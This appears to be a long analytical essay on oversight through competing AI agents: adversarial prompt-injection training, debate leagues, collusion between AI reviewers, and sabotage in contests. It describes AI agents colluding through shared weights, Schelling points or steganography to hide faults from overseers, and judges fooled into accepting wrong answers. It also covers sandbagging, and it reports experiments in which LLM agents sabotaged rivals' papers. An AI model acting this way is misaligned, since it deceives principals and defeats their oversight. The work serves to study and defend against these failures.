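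The benefit for the attacker was clearer. When it trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas in self-play no tactic made up more than 30%. *Active Attacks* (2025) describes a related method that periodically retrains the target on the attacks found so far, so that old attacks stop earning reward. In cross-attack tests against the previous best method, this raised the success rate from 0.07% to 31.28% with only 6% more computation.

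Liu and colleagues also prove that at equilibrium the defender gives a safe response to every prompt. The defender can always refuse, which they assume earns zero. If some prompt led to a harmful answer, the attacker would use it and the defender would score below zero. The defender would then do better by refusing, so the two could not be at equilibrium. But "safe" here means judged safe by the model that assigns the reward, and nothing guarantees that training reaches the equilibrium.

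OpenAI trained its attacker model, GPT-Red, against a population of defenders. In early experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues often saw the attacker settle on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, it learned to probe each one for its own weaknesses, and attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others. In a controlled comparison, defenders that trained against a learning attacker improved faster and became more robust than those that faced frozen attackers. OpenAI then trained its production model, GPT-5.6, on GPT-Red's attacks. On scenarios held out from training, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. Earlier models did worse, but they differ from GPT-5.6 in other ways too, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method.

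*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest counterpart to AlphaStar's league. An attacker plants instructions in the emails, web pages and files that a defender reads while doing a user's task. Each trains against the other's current version and four frozen past versions. Programs check whether the attack succeeded and whether the defender finished the task. The results below are for attackers that adapt to the defender's behavior.

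| How the defender trained | Tasks completed safely | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.6% | 41.3% |
| Fixed attacks | 46.7% | 31.0% |
| Current attacker only | 52.9% | 28.1% |
| Current and past attackers | 54.8% | 25.8% |
| Current and past attackers, then imitation of other models | 76.2% | 0.2% |

Training against an attacker that learned raised safe completion by about six points, and adding stored past attackers raised it by only two. Zhang and colleagues evaluated each model three times but trained the full system only once, so the two points could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the last step, in which the defender imitated successful runs by two other models. The stored attackers helped in this step too. The defender finished with 75.4% safe completion when it imitated runs against them, compared with 65.0% when it imitated runs against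 fixed attacks.

Zhang and colleagues then froze the finished defender and continued training an attacker against it, as a main exploiter does. The attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.59%. This is encouraging, but the attacker and defender started from the same base model, and the researchers warn that a different kind of attacker might find weaknesses this one misses.

Together, these experiments support using opponents that learn and that differ from each other. They give less support for keeping old opponents, which was very important in StarCraft. One possible reason is that language-model attackers return to earlier strategies less often. Wallace and colleagues found that later versions of their attacker did better against nearly every version of the defender, old or new.

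### When the winner depends on a judge

A program can determine who won a game of StarCraft, and it can usually check whether an attack made an agent leak a file. Even simple checks can go wrong. Some of the attackers that Wallace and colleagues trained learned to make harmless requests for which the automatic checker would count a proper answer as a violation. The principal usually has no program that can check honesty and has to rely on a judge.

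*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that training a model to win a judge's approval can raise approval without raising accuracy. A small model answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. The prompts kept it from reasoning at length, so only about 21% of its answers were right. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. A separate panel of models from three different families, all of which had to agree, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

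This was not a league, and the gap was much smaller when the model could reason properly and got most answers right. But a league could make the same problem worse. Suppose the opponent in the earlier table that the agent beats only 20% of the time wins debates by fooling the judge. The selection rule would give this opponent 57% or 71% of the agent's games. The agent might learn to expose the trick, if the judge can follow the explanation. Otherwise it does best by learning the trick itself, and the league saves copies of the agent for others to learn from. Kenton and colleagues avoided this outcome with a single opponent and a frozen judge, but they warn that without limits on the players, training may produce critics that specialize in hacking the judge. The section on trained contests covers how trained debaters perform against opponents they did not train with.

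A league for honesty would therefore need a way to decide at least some matches by the truth. The designers could plant errors in the work, or use questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. If an exploiter then won on a false verdict, it would have found a fault in the judge, and the designers could use the example to repair the judge without rewarding the exploiter.

Zhou found one effective repair, which was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt merely told it to work out the answer again. But this helps only to the extent that the judge can solve the problem itself, and a principal most needs rival agents when the judge can't.

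The judge can also learn along with the players. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains an evaluator together with an attacker and a defender, on the grounds that fixed evaluators cannot stay reliable for long. The evaluator still needs some source of correct verdicts to learn from. With a third learner, the convergence guarantees also no longer apply, and testing requires many more evaluations. 100 versions each of author and reviewer give 10,000 pairings, and adding 100 versions of the judge gives a million combinations.

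The league would also need many kinds of dishonest opponent. Vinyals and colleagues found human games critical to keeping AlphaStar's strategies varied, but there is no comparable record of how an AI agent might mislead a reviewer. To tell lies from honest errors, the designers would need evidence of what an agent believed, as well as the right answer. They would also need to know that league members were trying to win, because win rates determine who plays whom, and an agent that lost on purpose (sandbagging, discussed in its own section below) would distort those rates.

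No published league seems to train language models for honesty in this way, though some of the parts exist separately. Zhang and colleagues use stored opponents and exact checks, but they train agents to resist planted instructions. Kenton and colleagues train an author and a reviewer on mathematics problems with known answers, but without a stored population of opponents. Mathematics and programming would be natural places to combine the two approaches, because the designers can check who was right. They would then have to test whether agents that learned to be honest there stay honest on questions that nobody can check.

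## The case that rivals will collude

Debates and leagues work only if the opponents try to beat each other. Economists have long doubted that a checker will reliably do this, because the checker and the worker can often both gain from a deal. A worker who has made a mistake has a reason to offer the checker something for keeping quiet, and if the two meet often, each can punish the other for breaking the deal. AI agents might reach such deals more easily than people, because they may be copies of the same model and may not need to discuss the deal.

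### The price of silence

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an organization with a principal, a supervisor and a worker. In one example, the worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the principal sees only that the pieces have arrived. The supervisor inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. If the supervisor and the worker cannot trade favors, a fixed wage gives the supervisor no reason to lie, and the principal can cut the worker's pay for each reported fault.

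Now suppose that the worker can reward the supervisor in ways the principal cannot see, and that a clean report earns the worker a $1,000 bonus. A supervisor on a fixed wage gains nothing by reporting a fault, so even a small favor buys silence. The principal therefore has to offer a bounty for evidence of faults, and the bounty has to beat the worker's best offer. Let *L* be what the worker loses if the evidence comes out, and let *k* be what the supervisor gains from each dollar the worker spends on favors. The bounty *s* then has to satisfy

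*s* > *kL*.

If the worker can pay in cash, *k* is 1 and the bounty must exceed $1,000. If the worker can offer only favors, worth 60 cents to the supervisor for every dollar they cost, *k* is 0.6 and any bounty above $600 is enough. A larger bonus would motivate the worker more, but it would also raise the bounty needed for each honest report.

This condition covers deals that the two make after the supervisor has found something, but they could also agree before the work starts. With cash payments and a bounty of $1,001, a faulty piece brings the pair $1 more than a clean one and saves the worker the trouble of doing the job properly. The pair therefore gains by making a fault on purpose, reporting it and splitting the bounty. Any bounty low enough to prevent this is too low to prevent bribery. Tirole found that when the principal has no other evidence of quality, as here, the supervisor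 is useless. The supervisor becomes useful again if the principal can tie the supervisor's pay to later evidence of quality, such as customer complaints.

The worker might also pay the supervisor not to inspect. Bac and Kucuksenel found in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (2006) that the principal can ignore such deals if inspection is likely to produce information cheaply. A simple calculation suggests why. If an inspection costs the supervisor *c* and finds evidence with probability *q*, the bounty has to exceed *kL* + *c*/*q*. With clumsy favors, a $20 inspection and a 20% chance of finding evidence, the bounty has to exceed $700, only $100 more than before. With a 2% chance, it has to exceed $1,600.

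Tirole expected people who secretly reward each other to do so mostly with something other than money, and this is even more likely with AI agents. A reviewer might pass a weak piece of work today because its author will review the reviewer's own work tomorrow. An author can also use threats. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies an agent who threatens to retaliate against a monitor for reporting it. If the principal acts only after a report, any action reveals that the monitor reported the agent. The principal does better if its actions depend less closely on reports, for example if it sometimes investigates without one.

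A second reviewer hired to watch the first may need watching too. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models a chain of guardians in which any two neighbors can strike a bargain to avoid a punishment that would leave them worse off together. If rewards and punishments are limited in size, nobody in the chain guards anybody. But Strulovici assumes that the guardians have no ethical motives. An AI reviewer whose training has made it even somewhat honest would refuse some of these bargains.

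### Why it matters if they meet again

A reviewer that overlooks another agent's faults today has to trust that agent to return the favor. Repeated meetings can make that trust unnecessary. Suppose two agents review each other's work every round. If both expose the faults they find, each earns 1. If both overlook them, each earns 3. If only one exposes the other's faults, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. In a single round, exposing faults pays more whatever the other agent does, so the principal gets honest reviews.

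Over many rounds, the agents can follow a different rule. Each overlooks the other's faults until the other betrays it, and from then on exposes everything. The *discount factor*, δ, measures how much a reward in the next round counts compared with the same reward now. It is lower if the agent is impatient or if the two might not meet again. Colluding in every round is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Betraying the partner earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Collusion is at least as good as betrayal when

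δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

An agent that values later rewards as much as immediate ones would therefore stick to the deal if it had at least a 50% chance of another round with the same partner. The principal can raise this threshold in several ways.

| What the principal changes | Lowest δ at which collusion holds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| Betrayal earns 9 instead of 5 | 0.75 |
| The partner learns of a betrayal one round late, so the betrayer earns 5 twice | 0.71 |
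| Each agent gets a random partner from a pool of ten every round, and news of betrayals does not spread | 0.91 |

Above the threshold, collusion is possible but not certain. Exposing each other in every round is also an equilibrium, and the model does not determine which one the agents will reach. Collusion also fails if both agents know which round is the last. Neither has anything to lose by betraying the other in that round, so a promise to cooperate in it cannot support cooperation in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

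Both agents must also gain from colluding. Debaters in a zero-sum contest can't both gain unless they share an interest that the reward doesn't cover, such as saving effort.

How far the repeated game applies to AI agents depends on what they remember. An agent with no record of earlier tasks cannot punish a betrayal, but many agents keep notes or read files that other agents have written. Training can also produce collusive habits without a deliberate plan. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites simulations in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating. A separate section below covers experiments with language-model agents.

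### Copies that need no message

Hammond and colleagues point out that software is easy to duplicate, so developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. An author and its reviewer may therefore share the same *weights*, the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior, as they do by design in the self-play version of adversarial review.

If two identical agents in the single-round game above face the same situation and always choose alike, neither can betray the other, and the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each. An agent that takes this into account will overlook its copy's faults, even if the two exchange no messages and never meet again. The agents don't have to be perfectly alike. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability *q*, overlooking faults earns 3*q* on average and exposing them earns *q* + 5(1 − *q*). Overlooking is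 better when *q* is more than 5/7, or about 71%.

The calculation treats an agent's own choice as evidence of what its partner will choose, and decision theorists disagree about whether that is rational. An agent that takes its partner's choice as fixed will still expose the faults, because doing so earns more whatever the partner does. So shared weights make silent coordination possible, but the agents must also treat their own choices as evidence of their partners', or have learned habits in training that have the same effect.

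Agents with different weights may still coordinate if they had similar training. A *Schelling point* is an option that people choose without consulting each other because it stands out, such as the main entrance when two friends agree to meet at a museum but don't say where. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents built on the same underlying model are more likely to settle on the same Schelling point. For example, two reviewers might both treat a certain kind of shortcut as too minor to mention.

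Collusion is hard to identify because a reviewer that reports no fault may have missed it. If the reviewer was trained on the same data as the author, it may have the same blind spot. The principal can't distinguish this from a reviewer that noticed the fault and kept quiet, but a larger bounty would help only in the second case.

### Drexler's reply and his critics

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) rejects the claim that advanced AI systems would inevitably collude. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates Drexler's argument that designers choose the conditions that make collusion easy or hard. Collusion is easy for a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do, but hard for many different systems with narrow tasks, opposed objectives and few channels between them, especially if each answers one question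 at a time and knows little about the wider situation.

Drexler thinks designers would want most of these features anyway. Having several different systems propose answers gives the principal more to choose from, and a variety of critics finds more mistakes. Using the same fixed model on separate questions gives stable results and leaves the model no history with the others on which to build a deal. The individual systems do not have to be trustworthy as long as each expects that one of the others will expose it.

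How much extra reviewers help depends on how independently they decide. Suppose ten AI reviewers have noticed a serious fault, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it despite an incentive to stay silent. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. If they are copies that always decide alike, it is still 70%. For one honest report to be enough, the judge must also be able to verify it. Otherwise, the judge might side with the nine reviewers who said nothing.

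Critics doubt that designers can maintain these conditions once the systems are much more capable than people. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023) gives three ways such systems could reach an agreement. The first is that they would reason alike. There are many ways to reason badly, but better reasoners should become more similar, so each system could predict the others by working out what it would do itself. The essay compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they give the police the same alibi without having agreed on one. The humans are like a third criminal, whom the two know less well and whose story doesn't match.

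The second way for rival systems to collude is to inspect each other's code. Systems that understood their own goals precisely could agree to build a successor that pursued a weighted mix of them, and each could check that the others had kept to the agreement. People could not join because they would not know how to write down their own goals precisely enough to include them.

The third way requires neither ability. The essay observes that powerful groups that hate each other, such as rival colonial nations, often still cooperate against a weaker one. Its explanation is that the powerful groups negotiate with each other far more often and in more detail than with the weaker group, so they can make counteroffers that the weaker group never hears about. Similarly, a reviewer might receive a bounty offer from the principal but exchange thousands of messages with the author. The two might also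 use *steganography*, hiding a message inside ordinary text, for example through slightly odd phrasing.

These objections do not show that every design would fail. Drexler's conditions are most plausible for systems that answer isolated questions, and two of the critics' three routes to collusion need abilities far beyond those of ordinary reviewers. The argument about communication applies more widely, because agents that work together for days already exchange much more text than any principal will read. A debate between two copies of one model also lacks the number and diversity of systems that Drexler recommends, and depends mainly on opposed rewards.

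### Planting faults to test the reviewer

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a way to motivate a monitor whose checking takes effort and whose findings nobody else can see. An earlier version (Rahman, 2010) begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who wants Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills. If she pays him for finding a mismatch, he will always report one. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. So on some nights she secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he does not. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

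Airport security uses a similar test when it adds images of bombs to the screens that inspectors watch. A principal with AI agents could plant faults in some of the work the reviewer receives. Suppose checking a piece takes effort worth 1 to the reviewer, and the principal plants faults in 5% of the pieces. Under Rahman's formula, the principal pays about 1.05 (1/0.95) when the reviewer passes an untouched piece, 20 (1/0.05) when it flags a planted fault, and nothing for a wrong answer.

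A reviewer that passes everything or flags everything without looking earns 1 on average. A reviewer that checks every piece earns 2 but spends 1 on effort, so it also nets 1. If the principal raises both payments slightly, checking becomes the best choice.

This example assumes that the author makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that 20% of the untouched pieces contain a genuine fault that the reviewer cannot tell from a planted one. A fault the reviewer finds then has a 21% chance of being planted, because planted faults are in 5% of all pieces and genuine ones are in another 19%. Flagging the fault earns 4.2 on average, and staying silent earns 0.8. The reviewer should therefore report every fault it finds, although the principal pays only for the planted ones. An author and reviewer also gain nothing by staging a fault, because the principal knows it did not plant that one.

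But the author usually knows which faults are its own. If it can tell the reviewer that a fault is genuine, the reviewer can safely stay silent and collect the 1.05. Rahman acknowledges this weakness in a related example, where the principal secretly asks a worker to slack off now and then to see whether the monitor notices. If the worker tells the monitor about these requests, both can avoid their work. Rahman describes payments that remove the worker's incentive to share this information for free, but these payments cannot stop the monitor from buying it.

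So the planted faults have to look like real ones, and the author must not be able to tell the reviewer which are which. The principal also has to remove the planted faults afterward. It can test only for kinds of fault it knows how to make, so a reviewer might pass every test and still overlook a kind of dishonesty the principal has never thought of.

### Rewarding the first to report

Competition authorities often break up cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, the company MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest the same for AI agents. The first to report a deal and hand over its logs would escape punishment and keep its reward, while later reports would earn less. Each agent would then have a reason to report first.

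The reward may have to be large. In the repeated game above, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values continued collusion at 30. If it reports its partner now and the two compete from the next round on, the later rounds are worth 9. The report itself must be worth more than 21, unless the agent also fears that its partner or an auditor will expose the deal first. A reward that large would also tempt agents to abuse it. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could take turns colluding and reporting to collect it, or file false reports against competitors.

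One alternative is to protect the agent that breaks the deal from retaliation. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal for pricing programs in which the principal guarantees the income of the first program to cut its price, but only if the others cut theirs to punish it. If everybody believes the guarantee, collusion collapses and the principal never has to pay. An equivalent rule would compensate a reviewer that reported a fault and then received unfairly harsh reviews. The principal would need some way to tell whether the reviews were unfair.

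Leniency also assumes that agents know they are colluding. An agent that learned a collusive habit in training may not know it has anything to confess. The threat of punishment is also weak, because an operator can easily reset, copy or modify an agent. Idowu and colleagues note that sanctions lose their force unless an agent keeps the same identity over time.

### Rotating agents and limiting what they can say

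Tirole argued that long relationships help coalitions hold together, which may explain why organizations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Breaking up these relationships could work because an agent that rarely meets the same partner loses little by betraying it, as the last row of the table above shows. Idowu and colleagues suggest rotating partners, model versions and overseeing agents, and hiding identities so that agents cannot recognize old partners.

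Rotation works only if an agent's new partners don't know about its past betrayals. If the agents share a log and all of them punish anyone who breaks a deal, the threshold falls back to 0.5, however large the pool is. Rotation also does little if every agent in the pool is a copy of the same model, because each new partner will behave like the old one. Idowu and colleagues therefore recommend agents with different architectures, training and developers. If one model is much better than the rest, however, the principal then has to rely on weaker reviewers.

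Limits on communication make it harder for agents to reach a deal and to see whether a partner is keeping it. Idowu and colleagues compare open auctions, where bidders can signal to each other and punish a rival at once, with sealed-bid auctions, where a cartel member can undercut the others before they notice. A principal could likewise collect every review before any agent sees another's, restrict messages to what the task requires, and release results late or only as averages.

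Limits on communication between agents have to cover every useful channel, and agents could still signal through the timing or order of their actions. The limits also don't stop copies from coordinating if they can predict each other without a message. They can make honest work harder, since a reviewer often needs to ask the author what the work is meant to do. They can also undermine leniency, because an agent with no easy way to send a message may have no easy way to report a deal.

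## The case that competition breeds sabotage and deceit

Agents that never collude can still compete in ways that harm the principal. A prize for the better of two agents gives each a reason to do good work, and an equally strong reason to make the other's work worse, or at least look worse. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) gives the example of Microsoft, which once ranked employees against each other in reviews. An engineer there reported that people openly sabotaged their colleagues' efforts, and that some did it more subtly by withholding information.

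### Why damage pays as well as effort

It is often easier to see which of two people did better than to measure how well either did. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) used this to explain why firms pay workers by rank. A judge who can compare two AI agents' answers but cannot score either one is in the same position as those firms.

In their model, two workers compete for a prize, and each worker's output is effort plus luck. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, considered workers who can also harm each other. Let *e* be an agent's effort and *s* the damage it does to its rival, both measured in points of output. The first agent's output is *e*₁ − *s*₂ plus luck, and the second's is *e*₂ − *s*₁ plus luck. The first agent therefore wins if

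*e*₁ + *s*₁ + luck₁ > *e*₂ + *s*₂ + luck₂.

An extra point of effort or damage changes the result only if the agent would otherwise have lost by less than a point. For two evenly matched agents, the chance of this is roughly *g*, the probability density of a tie. If *D* is the gap between the winner's and the loser's prize, the extra point is worth *Dg*. Each agent adds effort until the next point would cost more than that, and does the same with damage. In equilibrium,

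marginal cost of effort = marginal cost of sabotage = *Dg*.

A larger prize gap therefore raises both effort and sabotage. A noisier judge lowers *g*, which weakens both, but if the principal widens the gap to restore effort, sabotage rises again too. The same equation applies to deceit about one's own work, because a faked point counts as much as an earned one.

Suppose the difference in luck is equally likely to be anything from −50 to 50 points, so *g* is 1/100. The marginal cost of effort starts at zero and rises by $1 with each point. The marginal cost of damage starts at $15, because of the risk of detection, and rises by 50 cents with each point.

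| Prize gap | Value of an extra point | Effort | Damage done to the rival | Output left per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| $1,500 | $15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| $2,000 | $20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| $2,500 | $25 | 25 | 20 | 5 |

Raising the prize increases output until the prize reaches $1,500. Beyond that, each additional $100 adds one point of effort and two points of damage, so output falls. This happens whenever the marginal cost of sabotage rises more slowly than that of effort. The agents gain nothing from the damage, since it cancels out and each still wins half the time. Lazear's remedy is to narrow the gap between what winning and losing pay, here to $1,500. Better detection would also work. If it raised the cost of the first point of damage to $25, none of these prizes would lead to any sabotage, and the largest would produce 25 points of output per agent.

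The damage doesn't cancel out if only one agent is willing to sabotage the other. With a gap of $2,000, an agent that does 10 points of damage to an honest rival wins 60% of the time, and with a gap of $2,500 it wins 70%. This is especially worrying if the principal uses the contest for training, because training would reinforce whatever the saboteur did.

Chowdhury and Gürtler found that saboteurs usually target their most able rival, who is the greatest threat to them. In contests with several rounds, the leader is the natural target, so an agent may hold back early on to avoid taking the lead.

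### What people do when they rate their rivals

An AI agent may be unable to alter a rival's work, but adversarial review asks it to report on that work. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) tested what people do in this situation. In groups of eight, 160 students spent 30 minutes printing letters and putting them into envelopes they addressed by hand. They earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality, and in some groups the best worker also received a $25 bonus. Afterward, the students counted and rated each other's envelopes. In some groups these reports affected pay, and in others only a supervisor's did. A letter carrier with nothing at stake also assessed every envelope.

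| How pay worked | Envelopes made | Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | Adjusted for quality by the other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Bonus, supervisor decides | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Bonus, other students' reports count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The bonus increased output when the supervisor decided who won. When the students' reports on each other counted, output fell below the level with no bonus. Those reports were about two envelopes lower than the letter carrier's assessment. In nine cases, a student reported that a competitor had produced nothing.

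A false report doesn't destroy any envelopes, so the fall in real output needs another explanation. In the simple model above, an agent that expects sabotage works as hard as before. But these students' scores were the number of envelopes *multiplied by* a quality rating, so a student who expected a low rating gained less from making another envelope. An extra envelope adds 0.8 points at a fair rating of 0.8, but only 0.4 if rivals cut the rating to 0.4. Only 60% of students in the last group expected the others to report their output correctly, and once Carpenter and colleagues controlled for this expectation, the fall in output disappeared. But they asked students about it after the work was over, so some may have expected bad ratings because they knew they had worked badly.

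*Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics* (Dugar and Kamei, 2025) reports a similar test with 630 experienced vegetable packers in India. Groups of three packed tomatoes for three minutes at a time. Each group shared 1,400 rupees, but the gap between the winner's pay and the others' varied. In some groups an expert rated the work and decided who won. In others the packers rated each other, and the expert secretly rated the work too.

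When the expert decided, widening the prize gap from 200 to 800 rupees raised performance from 73 to 87 points. When the packers decided, performance as measured by the expert rose only from 72 to 74, while the packers' scores for each other fell from 66 to 51. The ranking from the packers' ratings differed from the expert's in roughly 30% to 40% of groups. The two versions took place in different months and villages, so comparing them is less reliable than comparing prize gaps within each.

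The packers also chose the prize gap for a final round. When the expert was the judge, all of them chose a gap of 800 rupees over one of 200. When they rated each other, 91% chose the 200-rupee gap. They were evidently willing to compete but did not trust each other to judge the result.

The packers' false reports were mostly about quality, which is harder to check than a count. With the 800-rupee gap, their counts were 4% below the expert's and their quality ratings were 29% below. A principal should therefore expect a dishonest AI reviewer to make vague complaints, such as that a program is badly designed, rather than claims that a single test could refute.

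*Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, in The Conversation, describes another experiment, which imitated scientific publishing. In it, 144 people drew pictures, submitted them to exhibitions and reviewed each other's submissions. Either every accepted picture earned a fixed reward, or all the accepted artists shared one. When they had to share, many reviewers deliberately marked down pictures submitted to the same exhibition as their own. Reviewers also agreed less and rejected more good pictures. Competition made the pictures more varied and innovative, but 620 outside raters did not find them more creative on average.

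In other settings, too, larger prizes have the effect the model predicts. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2011) found that both effort and sabotage increased with the prize gap in a laboratory experiment. People sabotaged less when the experimenters called it "sabotage", which suggests that the wording of an agent's instructions could also matter. When Spanish football raised the points for a win from two to three, teams fielded more attackers but also committed more fouls. Carpenter and colleagues report that scoring did not change overall.

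### How collusion makes sabotage pay

Sabotage is less attractive when there are many contestants. An agent that works harder improves its chances against every rival, but an agent that damages one rival out of 99 also helps the other 98, so it takes all the risk for a small part of the benefit. A contest between two agents doesn't have this deterrent, because the saboteur gets the whole benefit.

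Collusion can also remove the protection that larger contests provide. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 6,660 scientific conferences in which every researcher submits papers and also reviews competitors' papers. Each conference accepts the top 27% of papers in each research area. A saboteur scores a rival's paper two levels too low, and a colluder gives an ally's paper the top score. The organizers audit 1% of dishonest reviews and impose a two-round ban on the reviewers they catch.

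When sabotage pushes out a paper, a rejected paper takes its place. If there are 50 candidates for that place and the saboteur wrote two of them, the saboteur has a 4% chance of benefiting. If the saboteur belongs to a ring of five researchers who each have two papers among the 50, the ring has a 20% chance of benefiting, while the risk of an audit is the same. A ring multiplies the value of each act of sabotage by the number of its members. In the simulations, rings that could also sabotage always gained more than rings that could only collude, and their members marked down outsiders more often than other reviewers did.

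Collusion changed which papers were accepted but had almost no effect on the correlation between scores and quality, whereas sabotage reduced that correlation by 0.20. A principal who checks only whether scores track quality overall could therefore miss a collusion ring.

Simulated researchers committed sabotage much more often when their past scores determined how many papers they could submit later. With a fixed limit, they took 10% of their opportunities to sabotage, and the total value of accepted papers fell by 1.5%. When the limit depended on past scores, they took 61% of their opportunities, and the total value fell by 13.5%. A principal who gives highly rated agents more work or computing power creates a similar incentive.

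Li and colleagues then let language models make the decisions in smaller conferences of 50 researchers. With a fixed limit, DeepSeek agents in a ring took 75% of their chances to sabotage outsiders, while agents outside the rings took 12%. For Qwen agents, the figures were 30% and 13%. When Li and colleagues told ring members to care only about their own papers, the rates fell to 39% for DeepSeek and 26% for Qwen, still well above those of other agents. Belonging to a group seems to encourage sabotage even without a shared reward.

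But the instructions listed a dishonest score as a permitted option and included the probability of an audit, which was small, so the experiment does not show that agents would think of sabotage themselves. It also didn't reproduce the loss of value. In the DeepSeek conferences with a fixed limit, the total value of accepted papers was 8% higher when sabotage was possible, probably because authors submitted papers more often. A later section covers other experiments on AI agents under competitive pressure.

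### When harming a rival helps the principal

Some ways of harming a rival are what the principal wants. Chowdhury and Gürtler observe that exposing a politician's lies can count as sabotage, although it informs voters and discourages lying. Debate relies on the same incentive to expose a rival's lies. The envelope and tomato experiments are a poor model of debate in this respect, because nobody checked the workers' reports before using them to set pay.

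Now suppose an accuser loses ten points whenever the judge dismisses its accusation. Reporting the real fault still earns $100, but reporting the invented one loses $125. Inventing faults is profitable again only if the judge believes slightly more than half of them. So the reply to the sabotage argument is sound only when the judge can usually check an accusation and is not easily fooled.

The principal could also pay a bounty for each verified fault and give no prize for rank. Two reviewers who each earn $100 per fault gain nothing by discrediting each other, unless only the first to report a fault gets paid. The reviewers still earn more when the author's work has more faults, so they should be able to read the work but not change it. They could also arrange with the author to stage faults, as in Tirole's model.

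### Contests with less to gain from sabotage

The packers' results suggest that one way to keep a contest is to stop the contestants from rating each other. When a neutral expert judged the work, a larger prize improved performance and nobody had to fear a rival's report. Competing AI agents should also work in separate environments, so that they cannot interfere with each other's files or tests.

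If the principal needs contestants to review each other, it should assign the reviews at random. In a simulated conference with 10,000 reviewers and random assignment, a ring of 20 got only 0.24% of its papers accepted through collusion. When the organizers granted 30% of allies' requests to review each other's papers, that share rose to 71%. Making reviews public so that victims can retaliate is riskier. Experiments have found that the threat of retaliation deters sabotage, but it could equally deter honest criticism, and it also keeps colluders from breaking their deal.

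A principal can remove the incentive to harm a rival by paying each agent for beating a fixed standard. Lazear and Rosen showed that, with the right standard and prizes, this motivates workers as well as a contest does. But an agent may still lie about its work to reach the standard, and the principal may be unable to measure the work well enough to apply it.

Debate has to rely on the contestants' reports about each other, because the judge needs to hear what each agent has found wrong with the other's case. Its protection against sabotage has to come from the judge's ability to check those claims.

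## The case for independent review without rivalry

Organizations rely on many checks that involve no competition. An auditor doesn't compete with the accountant whose books it examines, and usually earns the same fee whether or not it finds errors. Supporters of this model for AI agents think a check works when the reviewer is independent of the author, has the information it needs, and knows that checking is its job. In their view, a reward for winning is unnecessary and leads to the false alarms and sabotage described above.

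### Dividing the work and the information

*Separation of duties* means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, one employee approves a payment and another sends it, so a thief would need an accomplice. Organizations also limit who sees what. Banks forbid their advisers and traders to share certain information, and in many drug trials neither the doctors nor the patients know who received the drug. *Artificial Organisations*, by William Waites, argues that software can enforce such limits more strictly. A bank has to trust its employees to follow the rule, but an AI agent can't open a document if it has no function for retrieving it.

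Waites built a document-writing system on this principle. The Composer writes a draft from a set of sources. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and sends it back if any claim lacks support. The Critic sees the draft and the assignment but not the sources, because a reviewer who knows that the evidence exists may not notice that the draft fails to present it. The Critic scores the draft from 0 to 100, and the Composer revises until the score reaches 85.

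The system completed 327 of 474 small writing projects, at an average cost of $0.29. The Corroborator rejected 381 of the 733 documents it checked. In 98 projects with full records, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last.

One project called for a literature review, but the only source was a list of search results with titles, names and snippets. The Composer invented themes in its first draft, which the Corroborator rejected. The Composer then asked for clarification, which also failed. Its third attempt, a plain list of the papers, scored 28. On the fourth, it refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, and that response scored 85. Nobody had told it to refuse, although its instructions forbade fabrication.

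None of this shows that the information barriers helped, because Waites did not compare the system with a single agent or with a Critic that could see the sources. Tossing a coin would also produce the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents that he takes as a sign of real quality control. The Composer revised its drafts to satisfy the Critic, so the scores may have risen partly because it learned the Critic's preferences.

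All the agents were Claude 4.5 models, so they may have had the same blind spots despite seeing different documents. Dividing the checks also means that only one reviewer looks for each kind of fault. If the Corroborator misses an invented fact, the Critic can't catch it because it has no sources to check against.

### Auditors who no longer depend on the plants they audit

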